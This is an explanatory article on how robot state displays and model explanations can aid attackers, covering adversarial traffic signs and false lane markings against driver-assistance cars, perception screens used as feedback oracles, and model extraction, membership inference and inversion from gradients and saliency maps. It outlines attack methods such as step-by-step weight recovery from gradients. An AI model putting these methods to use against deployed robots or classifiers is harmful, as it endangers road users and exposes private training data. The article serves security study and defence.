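# Security risks of transparent robot interfaces: what displaying a robot's internal state reveals to attackers

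## What does a robot's state display show, and who can see it?

A state display is any output that shows people a robot's internal state: its perceptions, goals, plans, confidence, reasoning or faults. Examples include the passenger screen in a driverless taxi, the coloured light on a cleaning robot, and the log file an engineer opens after a collision.

Designers have good reasons to add such displays. People share roads, hospital wards and warehouses with machines whose behaviour is hard to read from the outside, and transparency is the most common principle in ethical guidelines for AI. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. But a screen or a lamp shows the same thing to everyone who can see it, including a person who wants to rob the robot,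 block its way, trick its sensors or copy its software. How much an attacker gains depends on what the display shows and who can see it.

### From passenger screens to log files

Automated cars have some of the best-documented displays. In robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a passenger screen shows what the car detects and the route it is taking (Waymo, 2024). According to Google Design, the screen draws the planned path in green and other vehicles as simple shapes. Pedestrians and cyclists appear in more detail, drawn from the points measured by the car's lidar (a laser range sensor). Text on the screen can give the reason for a wait, such as "yielding to pedestrians" (Waymo, 2019). The screen deliberately shows less than the car computes. TechRadar's *This 360-degree video shows how a Waymo self-driving car 'sees' the road* describes a fuller view in the company's public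 videos, with colours for different kinds of object and constantly updated speeds, projected directions and minimum safe distances.

A plan visualisation shows a robot's decisions rather than its perceptions. Researchers at the University of Bath built R5, a small tracked robot that chooses its actions from a ranked set of goals, each with conditions that trigger it. Their software, ABOD3, draws these goals and the steps beneath them as a diagram on a monitor. Each element flashes when the robot's planner calls it and then gradually dims, so a viewer can trace the last few decisions (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*).

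Engineers who work with neural networks often use saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. If a delivery robot stops on an empty pavement, a saliency map over its camera image might highlight a shadow that the vision model misclassified as a kerb.

Robots can also explain themselves in speech. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say aloud which behaviours it was choosing as it ran. In initial experiments, listeners understood the robot significantly better, an improvement comparable to that from a visual display. Waymo gives passengers a spoken warning about cyclists so that they don't open a door into one. A robot that answers questions can reveal more than one that only makes announcements. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot whose owner can ask "why did you do that?" or what it would do if she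 fell. A person who can ask a robot hypothetical questions can learn how it would behave without provoking the behaviour.

If a language model does the planning, the robot may produce a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate steps the model writes out before it answers or acts. A household robot told to clear a table might write that the glass looks fragile, that it will move the glass first, and that the family is usually out until six. Knowing the family's routine would help the robot schedule its work, but it would also help a burglar who saw the trace choose when to break in.

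External displays inform bystanders through lights, signs or projections, such as the path a warehouse vehicle projects on the floor ahead of it. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that no industry standard existed for such signals. Ford's test cars had a blinking screen above the windscreen, while the start-up Drive.ai put English text on the sides of its vans. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a later laboratory protocol with 30 participants and six designs, including a light bar, a written yielding message and a pair of "I see you" eyes. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes a roof sign that shows shifting grey and white rectangles to signal that the car will yield, and a yellow figure to signal that someone is crossing.

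Operators usually see more than bystanders do. Their dashboards use telemetry, the state and sensor data that a robot sends to its operator or maker. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) reviews a model with three levels of operator interface. The lowest shows the robot's current state, goals and progress. The next adds the reasoning behind its behaviour, and the highest adds predictions, with probabilities of success or failure based on past performance. An operator who steers a robot arm from a distance also uses the interface to send commands and receive feedback from the remote site.

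Event logs store the same kind of information for later. R5's planner reports the status of every plan element as it runs, with the elapsed time in milliseconds, and a laptop saves these reports to disk. Commercial vehicles have often recorded less. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, simple event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

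### Five groups with a claim to look

The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe became a full standard, IEEE 7001-2021, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to that stakeholder. Manuals and design records count, so the term covers more than state displays. Explainability is a subset of transparency, defined as the extent to which "the internal state and decision-making processes" of the system are accessible to non-experts.

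Information about causes matters most to an attacker, because someone who knows what makes a robot stop, turn back or unlock a compartment knows what to imitate.

P7001 names five groups of stakeholders, each with its own needs:

- End users want to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict it.
- The wider public and bystanders need to recognise a machine as a machine and to learn what data it collects about them.
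- Safety certifiers examine evidence of testing, and in demanding cases source code and details of the training data.
- Accident investigators need a record of events and, ideally, of the decisions inside the robot before the accident.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on what the other groups have, and on the manufacturer's own quality and risk documents.

The list sorts people by what they need to know, not by what they intend. A thief can book a ride and become an end user. A stalker on the pavement is a bystander. A competitor can buy the robot and question it at leisure, and an expert witness in a lawsuit may consult for a rival firm the following year. Each of them has legitimate access to some display, so none has to break in to read it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that transparency is in tension with security, which a sharper definition would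 not resolve.

### What a display does for an untrained viewer

Withholding state displays would have a drawback, because watching a robot is a poor way to understand it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson note in *Robot transparency* that even designers have difficulty decoding their own robots' behaviour by observation. They measured how much a display helps in two experiments with R5, which they report in full in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017).

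R5 roams a room in search of people. Its six goals are to sleep when its priority for rest has built up, to protect its motors, to keep scanning while it moves, to confirm the presence of a human, to back away from close obstacles, and otherwise to roam. For the first experiment, the team filmed R5 for about five minutes in a pen with various objects and a researcher. They divided 45 people into two groups, matched as closely as possible. In one group, 22 people saw only the film. The other 23 saw it beside the ABOD3 diagram, in which each goal lit up as it took control.

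Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the film was doing. One researcher, who did not know which film each participant had seen, scored each answer from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 6. The team dropped a fourth question because people had interpreted it in different ways. The second experiment ran for three days at a science centre in Bristol, where visitors watched the real robot. The monitor showing the diagram was on for some periods and off for others, and the team analysed answers from 55 adults.

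| Measure | Film only | Film and diagram | Live robot only | Live robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of description (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The evidence is strongest for the gain in accuracy, which was almost the same size in both settings. Differences this large would be rare if the diagram had no effect (p = 0.0065 for the film, p = 0.0013 for the live robot). The result on "thinking" is weaker, since it only just reached the usual threshold for significance online (p = 0.050) and was not significant when people watched the real robot (p = 0.50). In *What's that robot thinking?*, Wortham told general readers that viewers with the diagram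 were "twice as sure" that the robot was thinking. However, the question allowed only yes or no, so the experiment showed that more viewers answered yes but did not measure how sure they were.

A display can therefore give viewers a stronger impression of a mind at work without giving them knowledge of the mechanism. Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, worries that features that make a robot easier to read as a mind tend to obscure what determines its decisions. This concern largely does not apply to ABOD3, because it draws the planner's own events. Even so, viewers with the diagram earned little more than half the available marks. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, quote a viewer with a technical degree who had seen the diagram and still suspected that R5 might throw something into a bucket.

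The participants had no training on R5 and nobody explained the diagram to them, yet a few minutes with it nearly doubled their scores. This matters for security because someone with bad intentions could learn from the display in the same way. Neither experiment asked anyone to exploit what they had learned, however, so the results don't show whether strangers could use a display to do harm. Theodorou and colleagues at Bath warned that sensor data and internal state become a likely target for hackers once a robot makes them retrievable, though they also expected transparency to help people trace an attack as it happens.

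### Terms from computer security

Security engineers commonly sort harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a piece of information. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A stranger who copies R5's plan data breaches confidentiality, and one who feeds it a false command breaches integrity. A visitor can attack R5's availability without touching a computer. After seeing on the monitor that close obstacles make the robot reverse, the visitor can keep putting a foot in front of its sensors until it is stuck in a corner.

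A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can read from it or feed something into it. R5's attack surface includes its infrared and ultrasonic sensors, its monitor and its WiFi link. The link carries the planner's state reports to the laptop and, according to Wortham and colleagues, also carries commands to the robot. A channel added for transparency can therefore also give an attacker a route for sending input to the robot.

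An attacker who knows a model's internals can mount a white-box attack, while one who sees only inputs and outputs is limited to a black-box attack. A detailed display can give a black-box attacker some of the information needed for a white-box attack. Attackers often look for an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to cause a model to make an error. They can find one faster with an oracle, an output that shows whether an attempt worked, because they can use each result to improve the next attempt. A perception screen can serve as an oracle, since someone testing cardboard figures can see whether the screen draws them as pedestrians.

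Other attackers want the model itself or its training data. Model extraction is rebuilding a model, exactly or approximately, from its outputs or explanations. Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in the model's training data. A robot's movements can also reveal its goal or plan, even if it has no display. Legibility is how quickly an observer can tell from a robot's behaviour which goal it is pursuing. Obfuscation is acting so that the observer cannot tell which of several goals or plans is the real one.

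### New, usable and within reach

A display helps an attacker only if the attacker can access it, learns something new from it, and can use what they learn.

Information theory gives a way to measure novelty. Suppose a hotel robot is carrying a parcel to one of eight rooms, two on each of four floors, and an observer considers all eight equally likely. The observer's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the robot's screen reads "Floor 3", two rooms remain and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the display has removed 2 bits. But if the observer is standing on the third floor and sees the robot roll out of the lift before seeing its screen, they already know that only two rooms are possible, and the display removes no uncertainty.

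What counts, then, is the difference between the attacker's uncertainty with the display and without it, given everything else the attacker knows:

information gained = H(secret | prior knowledge) − H(secret | prior knowledge and display)

Here H is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. When the possibilities are equally likely, H is the simple logarithm above. Prior knowledge often lowers the observer's uncertainty before any display. For example, if the observer knows that one of the eight rooms receives half of all parcels and that the rest are spread evenly, that uncertainty is about 2.4 bits instead of 3.

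Bits measure how far a display narrows the possibilities, but they don't measure harm, so the information's usefulness to an attacker must be judged separately. The floor number helps a thief who plans to wait by the lift, but not someone who wants the robot's camera to misread a sign. Even one bit per answer can be very useful if the attacker can ask repeatedly, because twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining possibilities are enough to identify one among more than a million.

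Who can see a robot's state depends on where the display is. Any guest in the corridor can read a floor number on the robot's screen, but only staff, or someone with a stolen password, can read it on an operator's dashboard.

Two signs on the roof of a Waymo car differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. Waymo (2023) described an icon that warns other road users when a rider is getting in or out and a door may open. Everyone nearby can see the icon, but they can usually see the rider too, so an attacker gains at most a few seconds' notice. Waymo (2020) described a roof display that can show a rider's initials to help customers find the right car. Passers-by, who would not otherwise know whom the car had come for, can read the initials from the pavement. Someone waiting for a particular person could use them to identify that person's car.

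## Can showing what a robot perceives help someone fool it?

An attacker can use a perception screen as an oracle, checking what the robot perceives after each attempt to fool it. How much this helps depends on how detailed each reading is and how many attempts the attacker can make.

### Labels, scores and gradients

A perception model can give feedback at three levels of detail. A label names what the model has detected, such as "pedestrian". A confidence score measures how strongly the model favours that label. A gradient gives, for each part of the input, how fast the score would change if that part changed slightly.

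A delivery robot's screen might label an object as a pedestrian whenever the model's confidence is at least 0.50. Someone could make three small changes to a cardboard figure, one at a time, and watch the screen.

| Alteration | Label | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pedestrian | 0.92 | – |
| A | Pedestrian | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| B | Pedestrian | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| C | Pedestrian | 0.93 | +0.01 |

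With labels alone, the three attempts look like identical failures. The scores show that B is the most promising and that C makes things worse. A single gradient reading of the unaltered figure would have given all three effects. The gradient's advantage grows with the number of possible alterations. Measuring 1,000 of them separately takes 1,001 score readings, including one for the unaltered figure, but still only one gradient. But the gradient is accurate only for small changes.

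Scores also reveal more than labels when measured in bits. A label with two possible values carries at most 1 bit per reading, while a score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The passenger screens described earlier show something close to labels. Screens rarely show gradients, although some saliency maps plot them. Gradients can also help someone copy the model, as the next section explains.

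Attackers who see only labels can still succeed, but they usually need more attempts than those who see scores. The evidence comes from image-recognition software, not robots. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) developed attacks for settings with few queries, partial scores, or only labels. They also fooled the commercial service Google Cloud Vision, despite its limits on queries and information. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), an early label-only method often needed many queries, and later ones needed considerably fewer. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (2020) describes label-only feedback as more realistic and more challenging than scores.

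The number of attempts matters far more on a road than in software, because each query requires someone to put up a sign and drive past it, while software can answer a query in a fraction of a second.

### Altered signs on a television and a test track

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test on a production car by the automotive supplier Harman International. The researchers could see only the speed limit the car reported, not its model or the model's scores, so they designed their signs to fool a classifier they had trained themselves. They were relying on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. They initially expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to the car.

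To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the team showed about 1,500 on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. The car's own sign reader worked only when the car was moving, so the team used a separate classifier instead. They scored each altered sign by how often this classifier misread it from positions where it had read the normal version correctly. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the team checked these manually to choose the final set for printing.

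Morgulis and colleagues placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h, recording the car's readings from its internal data network rather than the dashboard. They counted a sign as successful if the car reported the false limit they had intended, or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored it. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and they did so on almost every lap.

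The 40% is a share of the signs that survived the selection, not of the original 1,500. It also comes from one car, tested when most commercial systems could read only speed limits. The team tested finished signs on the car and did not report using its readings to improve a design. The experiment therefore shows that a final label is enough to find out which signs work, but not how much a display would speed up the search for one.

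### Why most altered signs failed on newer cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system, and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, and the other three recognised only one of the two, giving five pairings of car and sign. The team designed each attack on two academic models, for 30 combinations (5 × 3 × 2). They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park.

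Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both involving a stop sign and the same car, worked in all three runs. Published success rates were a poor guide to these results. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. An attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

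However, Wang and colleagues did not adapt their designs to what each car displayed, so we can't infer from their low success rate how well an attacker would do by watching the screen and revising the stickers after every drive.

One likely reason for the failures is a design the team calls spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test this, the researchers kept each car still, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

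This makes a sign harder to hide, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A false sign needs to register only once. If the attack succeeds with probability p₁ at the first moment, p₂ at the next and so on up to pₘ, and the moments are independent, then:

probability of hiding a sign throughout = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

probability that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

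If an attack has a 90% chance of success at each of ten moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is almost certain. With only a 20% chance at each moment, a false sign would still appear at least once about 89% of the time, while a real one would stay hidden throughout in about one in ten million approaches.

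In practice, the ten moments are not fully independent, since the same stickers face the camera in much the same light. If the stickers always worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, hiding and faking would both succeed 90% of the time. Actual results probably lie between that case and full independence.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to attacks on academic models whose internals they knew. One attack hid a stop sign in 87.1% of camera frames on average, but its calculated success over a whole approach was 45.1%. For another attack, the corresponding figures were 56.8% and 6.6%. These results were calculated for cars at 25 to 35 mph, not measured on the road. Spatial memorization also doesn't fully explain which cars resisted attack, since the one car that did not store signs in this way resisted every attack, and the car that failed twice did store them.

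### What a held reading hides from an attacker

In the cars Wang and colleagues tested, the screens did not generally show detections as they happened. In the car that stored stop signs, the icon stayed on until the car had passed the sign. Speed limits appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign. The team did not study how this affects an attacker who uses the screen for feedback, so what follows is an inference.

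Suppose someone is trying to hide a sign, and that the car has an even chance of detecting it at each of ten independent moments. The information in one approach would depend on the display:

- A live display of every result would provide 10 bits.
- An icon that appears at the first detection and then stays on shows when the stickers first failed, but nothing about later moments. That is about 2 bits.
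- A speed limit that appears only after the sign shows whether the car detected it at all. Since at least one detection is almost certain (1,023 chances in 1,024), this provides about 0.01 bits.

An attacker who sees the correct speed limit can't tell whether the stickers failed once or ten times. A new sticker design that fails half as often would look no better than the old one. The held reading therefore hides the partial progress that makes an oracle useful, which matters for whether designers should deliberately delay or simplify displays.

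The robot's display hides less from an attacker trying to create a false sign, because a single success puts that sign on the screen. The attacker may still not learn which moment produced it.

### What access to the car's computer added

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent had much better feedback. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the team had gained root access (full administrative control) to the driver-assistance computer of a Tesla Model S. They could replace the camera image with their own and read the neural network's output directly.

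The automatic wipers show how seeing internal values helped the team. The car used a camera image to score how likely the windscreen was to be wet, from 0 to 1. With root access, the team raised this "rainy score" from 0.0113 to 0.8204 using changes that people could barely see. The wipers started when the score passed a threshold, for which the report gives 0.25 as an example. A driver would see no difference between scores of 0.01 and 0.20, because the wipers would stay off at both, but the researchers could see that 0.20 was most of the way to the threshold.

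Access also made attempts much faster. Each trial on the computer took at least one second, so 1,001 trials could take as little as 17 minutes. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours for 42 drives past signs, or roughly three minutes per drive. At that pace, 1,001 drives would take about 48 hours.

The lane experiments used the same kind of access. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that it could hide a lane line only with road markings so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. A photograph from this test shows the car's central screen with only the right-hand lane line drawn. The display therefore showed that the attack had worked, though the team had developed the attack with data from inside the computer. Creating a false lane was easier, and small stickers at an intersection led the car towards the wrong side of the road.

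*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, automated the search for markings that would create a false lane. The researchers located the camera image and the resulting lane image in the computer's graphics memory. For each frame, the lane image held 640 × 416 values, or more than 266,000, showing where the system detected a lane and with what confidence. The researchers used these values to score each candidate marking by how strong a lane it produced, and they also scored how visible the marking was.

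A screen that only shows whether the car has detected a lane line would not provide those numbers. It also would not let an attacker test many markings on the same stored camera image, with traffic and light held constant. Jing and colleagues considered placing stickers on a road instead and watching how the car reacted, but called this "very labor-intensive and error-prone".

In the final road test, the car, steering itself at an average of more than 40 km/h, followed a false lane 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and stressed that drivers must pay full attention, but did not mention a plan to fix the problem.

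Even with root access, Tencent Keen Security Lab did not have the network's gradients. Parts of the network existed only as compiled code, so the lab treated it as a black box. Detailed scores and fast, repeatable trials were enough to fool it.

### Newer tests on drones and vehicles

The most relevant recent test on robots is *FlyTrap* (2025), which reports attacks that draw a camera drone closer to the person it is following. In black-box tests on three consumer models, with ten flights each, the attack deceived all three. One manufacturer, DJI, shows the pilot what the drone is tracking by drawing a green box around the target. An attacker might be able to use that box to check whether an attack is working, but the published test did not measure how much this would help.

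Some attackers may not need to see the robot's display. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which one vehicle drives ahead of another and shows it images that steer it towards a destination the attacker chooses. The attacking vehicle changes the image as they drive, based on the victim's progress rather than anything on the victim's screen. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a small model car, so its performance in ordinary traffic is unknown.

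Studies of sign-recognition models still report high attack success rates. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 90% with a limited number of queries, using academic models and printed signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test using photographs of a real speed-limit sign with printed patches on it, taken from four distances. Four standard models classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and a defensive training method raised this to 12. But the greatest distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second, so the car would have had many earlier chances to detect the sign.

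*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail without changing what the vehicle did, because tracking, planning and control compensated for the errors. It therefore calls for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle responds to what it perceives.

### Can an attacker just buy the same robot?

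If a robot is on sale, an attacker can buy one and study its screen in private, so hiding the display from bystanders would protect little. Jing and colleagues assume this kind of access in their threat model, where the attacker owns a car with the same lane-detection system as the victim's but starts with no knowledge of how it works.

The argument is strong for weaknesses that every copy shares. An owner can repeat a test hundreds of times without anyone noticing, and may be able to access the computer as well as the screen. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked every time on one car failed on the others, so an attacker who knows the victim's model would do better to study a copy of that model than to rely on published designs.

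But a copy is useful only if it behaves like the target. Jing and colleagues tested one Model S, so they assumed that another car of the same model would react the same way. Software updates can also make the copy and the target behave differently. Tencent Keen Security Lab gained root access through a flaw in software version 2018.6.1, which Tesla fixed in version 2018.24. If an attacker's copy runs a different version from the victim's car, the attacker may be studying a different perception model.

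Some robots, such as robotaxis, are not for sale. A passenger can watch the screen but has to pay for each ride and can't feed images into the car's computer. The display may be the best feedback available to an attacker who rides as a passenger, so its level of detail matters more to them than it would to one who owned the robot. Without a screen, the passenger could still feel the car brake for a cardboard figure.

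A private copy also can't show what another robot perceives at a particular moment. If a security robot's screen marks everyone it has detected, an intruder who can see the screen knows whether to keep moving or stay hidden. Hiding the live view from bystanders can therefore be worthwhile even when anyone can buy the robot.

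## Can explanations give away the model or its training data?

An attacker who uses a model's gradients to alter a cardboard figure also learns something about the model. With enough explanations, the attacker may be able to copy the model (extraction) or work out whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference). A third attack, model inversion, uses a model's outputs to rebuild private data, such as a face photograph that someone else submitted.

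Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies that use explanations to carry out one of these attacks. Their review is narrower than Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of explainable learning in adversarial environments, and it excludes attacks that only falsify an explanation. None of the 25 studies tested a robot. Their targets were programs that classify data such as photographs, patient records and census data, so any conclusion about robots is an inference.

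### How one gradient exposes a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant. For example, a delivery robot might decide whether to stop from an obstacle's width x₁ and its distance x₂:

score = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

Someone who doesn't know the two weights and the constant can find them from three scores. An obstacle with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 scores 3. Raising x₁ to 2 gives 7, so the first weight is 4. Raising x₂ to 2 instead gives 1, so the second weight is −2. The constant is therefore 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

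Each score provides one equation, so recovering a model with 1,000 weights and a constant takes 1,001 predictions, chosen so that no equation follows from the others. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) gives the same count for logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability.

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input. One gradient therefore reveals all 1,000 weights, and a single prediction then gives the constant:

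b = f(x) − (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀)

An attacker needs only two readings instead of 1,001, provided both are exact. A rounded score narrows the range of possible weights but doesn't determine them, and a label reveals even less.

### Networks with a hidden layer

Neural networks are harder to copy because their gradients change from one input to another. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that an attacker can still recover a network with one hidden layer, of the form:

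f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ·x, 0)

The network has d inputs and h hidden units. Each unit i multiplies the inputs by its own weights, Aᵢ, and adds the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. The number wᵢ sets how much the unit contributes to the final score.

As long as the same units stay active, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient is constant. When unit i switches on or off, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ or its negative. The attack uses these jumps:

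1. Choose a random straight line through the space of possible inputs.
2. Compare gradients at points on the line, repeatedly halving the interval until it contains a single jump.
3. Subtract the gradient on one side of the jump from the gradient on the other. This gives one unit's weights, except for their sign.
4. Repeat until all h units have been found, then use predictions at 2h further inputs to work out the signs.

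An attacker who can query a network's gradients can, with high probability, recover an equivalent model. The number of queries needed grows as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. With predictions alone, it grows at least as fast as d × h. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has about 100,000 weights to find, and each gradient gives the attacker up to 1,000 numbers, compared with one from a prediction.

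The proof makes three assumptions about the hidden units' weights. Any such network can be rewritten to satisfy the first two, which are that each Aᵢ has length 1 and that no two point along the same line. The third is that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. The attacker must also be able to obtain exact gradients at any input they choose, including inputs that look like random noise.

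Milli and colleagues then tried a simpler method on ordinary image classifiers. They trained a copy to match both the original's predictions and its gradients, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10).

| Model copied | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1 | 784 |
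| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The advantage shrank for larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. They helped very little when the team used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, as an attacker who didn't know the original's design might. But smoothing the gradients to make a cleaner saliency map gave almost no protection.

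Later attacks need less prior knowledge or copy the model exactly. Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, which needs no real images. It reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar attack without gradients. Other attacks use counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input that would have changed the decision. Khouna and colleagues used them to recover decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. A robot that said "I would have stopped if you had been ten centimetres closer" would also reveal a point on its decision boundary.

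### Was this record in the training data?

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the set learns that person's diagnosis.

Shokri and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal membership. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records usually have little effect on the output. Near the boundary, small changes matter more and the gradient's values are larger and more varied. The attack therefore measures the variation in the gradient:

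variation = (g₁ − average)² + … + (gₙ − average)²

If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. They can set the threshold by training similar models on their own data, where they know which records were used for training.

The team ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the records in every test were from the model's training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

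| Dataset | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | No |

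A large gap between the two accuracies is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has partly memorised its training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, identifies overfitting as a main cause of membership leaks. The last two rows are consistent with this, since those models had barely overfitted. But the photograph models had overfitted badly and the attack still failed, because gradients vary so much between images that the effect of membership is hard to see. This matters for robots because their perception models mostly work on images.

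The gradient also did not add much to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. When Shokri and colleagues combined it with the model's predictions, the attack did no better than when it used only the stronger of the two. A display that already shows confidence scores may therefore leak as much about which records were in the training data as one that also shows gradients.

Newer attacks do work on photographs. Oksuz and colleagues report on a method by Liu and colleagues that uses a saliency map to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measures how the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100 it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. However, a version that chose the regions without using an explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the saliency map accounts for only part of the improvement.

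How alarming those rates are depends on what share of the candidates are members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack would correctly flag 22 to 37 people and wrongly flag about one. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a member, there would be 999,000 non-members for the same 1,000 members, and the attack would wrongly flag about 999 people. Fewer than 4% of the people flagged would then be members.

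The amount of leakage also depends on the explanation method. In *DeepLeak* (2026), which covers 15 methods, Oksuz and colleagues report finding up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks had. They also found that clipping, masking or adding noise to the explanations reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

### Explanations that show training records

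Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a decision. An attacker who sees such a record knows for certain that it was in the training data, whereas a gradient provides only statistical evidence of this.

Shokri and colleagues tested these example-based explanations on logistic regression models. They submitted each training record and checked whether it appeared among the five records given as the explanation. This happened for 24% of a set of dog and fish photographs, 21% of the Adult records and 63% of the Hospital records.

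Unusual records were often more exposed. Birds made up 0.6% of the photographs, and 84% of the bird photographs appeared in their own explanations. In the Hospital data, every record of a child under ten did. But Black people, a minority in the Adult data, were less exposed than average.

The team then tried to recover whole training sets without already having any of the records. The attack looks for inputs on which the records already found have no influence, so the next explanation has to show a new record. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish photographs, but only about 4% to 5% of the Adult and Hospital records. The photographs were easier because each one entered the model as 2,048 numbers, compared with 104 or 127 for the other records, which gave the attack many more directions to search. The attack used 2,048 queries for each photograph, or about 3.7 million in total.

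### Rebuilding a face from a heat map

The previous attacks target the people whose data trained the model, but *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on the people who use it. In its scenario, a service judges a person's emotion from a photograph and returns a saliency map with its answer. An attacker obtains the answer and the map, perhaps from a data breach or a social media post, but not the photograph.

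The attacker can still send their own photographs to the service and train a second neural network to rebuild those photographs from the answers and maps that come back. They then give this network the stolen answer and map. The researchers measured success by whether a separate face recogniser could name the person in the rebuilt image.

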